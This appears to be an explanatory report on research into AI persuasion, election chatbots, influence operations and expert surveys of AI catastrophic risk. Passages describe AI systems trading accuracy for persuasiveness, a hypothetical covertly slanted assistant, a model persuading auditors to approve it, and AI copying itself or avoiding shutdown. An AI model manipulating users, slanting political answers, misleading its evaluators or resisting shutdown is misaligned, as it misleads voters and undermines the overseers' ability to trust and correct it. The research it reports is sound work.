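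Tailoring messages to each person made them only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising. The researchers gave the models people's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics too, but no method increased persuasion by more than a point. Schroeder and colleagues worry about both the scale and the precision of AI influence campaigns, and this result suggests that scale is the bigger concern.

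### The trade-off with accuracy

The chatbots in the *Science* study made 466,769 claims that could be checked. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professionals, judged 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. Overall, the newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

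Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

False claims didn't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore gain little from false claims themselves. But someone who trains a chatbot only to persuade could spread many of them by accident, because the training doesn't reward accuracy. Such a chatbot could be built today, and it would be another example of the problem of omitted goods.

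The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy can be avoided, however. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on examples of successful conversations also improved accuracy without reducing persuasion.

### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's view of a policy may be easier than changing their choice of candidate. In a *Nature* study published at the same time, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100.

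Conversations about policy were more persuasive than ones about personality. In the policy conversations, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points and the pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

The effects were larger in similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one voter in ten there moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States. One explanation is that most Americans probably already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation, since the effects reached double digits and most voters had presumably thought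 less about the subject.

Even the American effect is large for politics, where advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. Facts again seemed to account for much of the persuasion, because in one trial the chatbots became about half as persuasive when they had to argue without facts or evidence. An AI fact-checker found that most claims were accurate, but that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to the facts.

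The American participants knew they were talking to an AI. Harari's proposed law requiring AI to identify itself might therefore protect people from persuasion less than he hopes, although using AI to fake a crowd of people would still become harder.

### From opinions to actions

Most ways that persuasion could lead to catastrophe require people to act or refuse to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (April 2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

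After conversations that averaged seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that had talked about a neutral topic. In a second experiment with new strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. The chatbots also persuaded people to give slightly more money to the organisations.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

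These correlations are very uncertain. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to stand out clearly from chance, and the strategies' effects on signing didn't differ much. But the experiments show that measuring opinions alone can be a poor way to predict which chatbot will move people to act.

The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not support the petition and the behaviour of people who already did. The effect on behaviour is relevant to the fear that AI could incite violence, because inciters look for people who are already sympathetic. But signing a petition is a very small step, and someone willing to do it may be far from willing to hurt anyone.

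### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with existing campaign advertisements. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments and counted how many people supported a policy instead of measuring shifts on a 100-point scale.

In the first experiment, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The experiment was also meant to test an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

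The comparison is a little unfair to the advertisements. People exchanged about seven turns with the chatbot, which takes much longer than watching a short video, and a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a conversation. A campaign needs to know how many votes it gains for its money, and the experiment didn't measure that.

The second experiment tested newer models without comparing them with advertisements. Their average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across both experiments, a model refused to argue for its assigned side in only one conversation, so the companies' safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this use.

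Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI persuades mainly through facts, although a chatbot can make many factual claims without naming a source.

### AI against expert persuaders

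Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations in total, to test whether AI is more persuasive than very skilled human persuaders. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments were about ten UK policy questions.

The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

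The AI did better than every group, even though the researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and practised on real participants. They also earned a bonus for each conversation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
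|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI was also more persuasive than the best individual human, a debater whose estimated effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

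The researchers then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions to help them catch up, and 43 took part. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said.

Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more factual claims, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment taken alone, and it led the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the second.

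The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

This suggests that the AI's main advantage is the amount of information it provides. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. People also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. They felt less understood too, but that rating fell only about half as much.

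The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. Judging by the reported increase from coaching, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slower AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The researchers also limited speed and length together, so the result doesn't show whether speed or length matters more. Fast, long messages might work partly because they give people less chance to think of objections.

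The AI's advantage might shrink in spoken debates. At a normal pace of around 150 words a minute, a person could say about 240 words in 95 seconds, close to the length of the AI's replies. An AI would gain little by talking faster than people can follow. Rapport and tone of voice might also matter more in speech, which could help either side.

People were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If that holds outside the experiment, the accuracy of persuasive chatbots will depend largely on the companies and campaigns that run them, because audiences won't be able to reliably tell when a chatbot is wrong.

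In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. But giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easy, and the canvassers might have done better face to face.

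### How long the effects last

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* study, and about a third of the effect remained in the US part of the *Nature* study. These results are evidence against the idea that participants were only being polite to the researchers.

The study of expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect on how much they donated. They had not planned the follow-up in advance,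 so it deserves a little more caution than the main results.

An effect of 1.9 points is impressive for one conversation of about 14 minutes, but it is far from lasting control over what people believe. Repeated conversations could have a larger and more lasting effect, because a person who talks to the same chatbot every day might hear its arguments again before the last effect has faded. The experiments haven't tested whether the effects add up or whether people get used to the arguments and stop responding.

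### Getting voters to reply

Participants in these experiments agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it, whereas campaigns have to find people who will talk to a chatbot without being paid.

During the 2026 midterms, some US campaigns used AI agents that texted voters and could hold a conversation with them. The agents answer from speeches, press releases and other approved material that the campaign supplies. Some try to persuade voters, while others mainly record voters' concerns. One company's system scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100.

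Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 85 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about one for every 58.

If the conversations had worked as well as those in the American part of the *Nature* study and changed one preference in 25, Vector's 3 million texts would have changed about 1,400 preferences across all the races it worked on, and Parsi's would have changed 16. Even these estimates may be too high, because the people who reply to a campaign's texts may already support it.

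Getting voters' attention therefore looks like the main limit on this kind of persuasion. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would help a campaign no more than doubling the number of people who reply. Vector says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, so a few voters do find the conversations engaging. A few hundred votes could decide a close race, and texts are cheap. But these figures are far from the mass change in beliefs described in the misinformation argument.

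Campaign chatbots also bring more ordinary risks. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that they could give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

### Chatbots as election advisers

The problem of getting voters' attention mostly disappears when they start the conversation themselves. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look up election information. The answers they get could matter more than any campaign's texts.

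NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes tests of seven major chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run some tests through a programming interface that may lack some of Claude's safeguards. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

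A study by the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, a much higher rate, according to the news agency AFP. One model gave Pennsylvania voters a deadline for requesting a postal ballot that was a week too late. The two studies used different questions and models, and may have counted errors differently, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

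Mistakes like these could keep some people from voting, but they are unlikely to push the whole electorate towards one side, because a wrong deadline affects supporters of every party. A consistent slant or deliberately planted false stories would be a greater danger to shared beliefs.

The chatbots did better on well-known conspiracy theories. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a nonpartisan policy institute, tested them on claims such as that voting machines were rigged. The leading chatbots rejected these claims even when users repeatedly pushed back. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). It seems easier for a chatbot to reject a claim that fact-checkers have checked many times than to recognise a new fake.

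Some chatbots will also help people decide how to vote. NPR tested five by posing as voters with different politics. All five refused at first to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts all but Gemini produced a list that matched the voter's stated views. The voter's own preferences determined the list, so this isn't persuasion, but it suggests that some people may be willing to let a chatbot choose for them, which would give the company behind it considerable influence.

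### Influence operations

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write fake journalism. The operatives had invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 made-up news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Ahmed's account of the operation does not include any estimate of how many people read or believed the stories.

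Propagandists can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already use. In late October, a clip that AI had probably altered appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers debunked it and said it had the hallmarks of a Russian campaign. When the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about the allegation, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. When AFP asked the same tools later, after fact-checks had spread widely, they cited the fact-checks. Google and Microsoft said their systems had updated as better information appeared.

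The Talarico case shows that chatbots may be least reliable in the first hours after a false story appears, when there are few corrections for them to find. During a bank run or an attack, people might most need accurate information in those hours.

Misinformation can do harm without changing many votes. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. He said AI's support for false conspiracy theories is part of the problem, though it is hard to know how many of these threats would have happened without AI.

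### After the midterms

Early assessments suggest that AI did not transform the election of 3 November. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Political analysts said the ads had not made a memorable difference, perhaps because many were absurd, such as one that showed Democrats in ancient Greek costume hiding inside a Trojan horse.

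We can't conclude much from the losses alone, since those candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also videos, which lack the back-and-forth that seemed to make chatbots so persuasive in most of the experiments. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell AI advertisements from others. That might make AI advertisements more deceptive, but not necessarily more persuasive than ordinary ones.

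The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation again failed to disrupt an election, as in 2024. Its explanation, much like that of Simon, Altay and Mercier, is that misinformation mostly reaches people already inclined to believe it. Cato generally opposes regulation of this kind, and it gives little direct evidence about what voters saw or believed in 2026. Still, its account is consistent with the low response rates to campaign texts. Bode and Groome (2026) are more cautious. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, which draws on a meeting of researchers just before the vote, they write that fundamental questions remain about how reliable and effective AI is in elections.

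An election without obvious disruption is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions but little evidence about small effects. If a campaign texted a million voters, had Vector's response rate and changed one preference in 25 conversations, it would change about 470 preferences, too few for any ordinary poll to detect.

A slanted assistant could have a much larger effect. If half of those million voters regularly discussed politics with the same chatbot, and it favoured one candidate strongly enough to change one preference in 25, that would be 20,000 people. The company wouldn't have to persuade anyone to reply to a text. It would risk being found out, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that a chatbot loses some of its influence when people think it is biased. But this loss wouldn't occur if nobody noticed the slant.

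So far, the strong effects come from studies of paid participants. There is no comparable evidence that AI persuasion has decided an election or changed a whole population's beliefs for long, let alone brought a society closer to catastrophe. Campaigns could provide some of this evidence by sending AI texts to a random half of their lists and surveying both halves after the vote, including people who ignored the texts. Measuring the influence of everyday assistants would be harder, because people use them for months or years and researchers would need the companies' cooperation.

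## Which arguments experts and institutions take most seriously

Experiments on persuasion test one premise of one argument. Researchers have asked experts to estimate the overall risk. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences.

### What AI researchers worry about

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion ranked second, at 79%.

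AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The top of the ranking barely changed, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

| Scenario over the next 30 years | Substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
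| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69% to 72% |
| Authoritarian governments use AI to control people | 69% to 72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69% to 72% |
| A powerful AI has wrongly set goals | 46% |

Researchers were much more likely to worry about misinformation than about AI with the wrong goals. But their level of concern doesn't show how likely they thought either was to cause a catastrophe. A researcher could be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they already humiliate people and help criminals commit fraud, without thinking they could bring down a civilisation. Another might think a misaligned AI could kill everyone but report little concern because that seems unlikely or far off.

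The format of the question matters too. Portfolio mentions a different survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

A small poll from October 2026 shows a similar pattern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the 103 researchers polled thought the main dangers were how people use AI and how it affects society. But about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

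### How likely they think extinction is

The AI Impacts surveys also ask for probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from 2023, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

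Grace and colleagues asked a different random group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer rose to 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

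About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey also gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the main question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. If 49% of people answer 10% or more and everyone else answers 5%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if the share answering 10% or more rises to 51%. The increase is probably real but smaller than the doubled median suggests.

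These estimates can't be used to tell which argument convinced anyone. The main question also covers outcomes that Carlsmith's estimate didn't, such as a war that started with propaganda, or people gradually losing influence without any misaligned AI.

### Who answers, and what they are experts on

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not bother to open a survey about its future.

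The effect could be large. Suppose 20% of researchers are very worried, and 20% of them reply, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. The overall response rate will be 10%, and 40% of the replies will come from very worried people, twice their true share. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that most groups they checked responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they couldn't check how worried the nonrespondents were.

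*Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, asked before a public event on the subject at Harvard. The altered wording and two more years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but I'd guess that most of it comes from self-selection, since these people had chosen to attend.

The bias could also run the other way. The organisers of the 2024 survey think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those people are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* describes interviews that Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google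 DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many worked on safety, so they are no more representative than the Harvard audience.

AI researchers might not know the answer, even if a survey sampled them perfectly. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting or in the non-technical factors that will shape the outcome. The 2024 answers about timing give good reason to take this warning seriously. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date they gave for the same chance with every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

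The lack of other expertise probably matters most for misinformation. An AI researcher may know better than most people whether a model can write convincing propaganda, but people who study wars are better placed to judge whether the propaganda would start one, and they aren't in the sample.

### When the question is about catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks from AI was to have catastrophic results by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

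False information was still among the five most severe risks but no longer ranked first. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the probabilities.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| Competition to build AI | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

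This fits the suspicion that researchers worry about misinformation mainly because of harms well short of catastrophe. But it doesn't clearly support the indifference argument, because people can misuse a system with dangerous capabilities even if it has no goals of its own.

The numbers are hard to take at face value. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance above 10%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 85%. But the risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could involve several of them, so the combined chance should be lower. The threshold for a catastrophe is also low. A loss of $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an event would have to be vastly worse to threaten humanity's future. An expert who gave false information a 12.8% chance of doing that much damage might still think it had almost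 no chance of ending civilisation.

### Do experts know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts who dismiss the risk have heard the case for it. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning, and asked how well they knew various concepts. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is not what the survey found.)

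About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, an idea people can accept without knowing its name. Only 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. While 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control. This disagreement is close to the crux of the arguments about indifference and unreflective pursuit, since both depend on AI having goals. One respondent thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, and expected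 slow damage to society instead, with fake news as one example.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It seems at least as likely that worry leads people to read the research. The sample also included a few safety researchers, many of them from the fellowship that supported the survey, and they would be both familiar with the concepts and worried.

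Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including one by Russell about alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the passages didn't differ significantly in their effects. But a few minutes of reading may not be enough to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

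### Disagreement that survives discussion

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, long discussions between the two sides should help. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk for such discussions. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.12%.

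Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between the groups.

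The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do serious harm, and whether that harm would be extinction or something less final. With so few participants, the exact numbers matter less than the fact that the two sides still disagreed after so much effort.

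### How institutions treat persuasion

Governments and companies have to decide which risks to prepare for without waiting for agreement. A joint publication can suggest more agreement than there is. Many governments supported the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, but its disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even of its chair.

Company safety frameworks are more revealing because they commit developers to specific tests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The revised framework focused on severe harms that OpenAI considered measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules for model behavior, a ban on political campaigning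 with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework. It was concerned that people could use a highly manipulative model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It said the change put its earlier research on manipulation into practice.

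The companies may disagree more about when to check for the danger than about the danger itself. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the harm depends mainly on how people use a model, because a test before release can't show how many voters will reply to a campaign's texts. But a test could show whether a model is good at persuading auditors to approve it, which a developer would want to know before relying on their approval. Usage rules and investigations also work only while the company controls access to the model, so they can do very little about open models like Llama.
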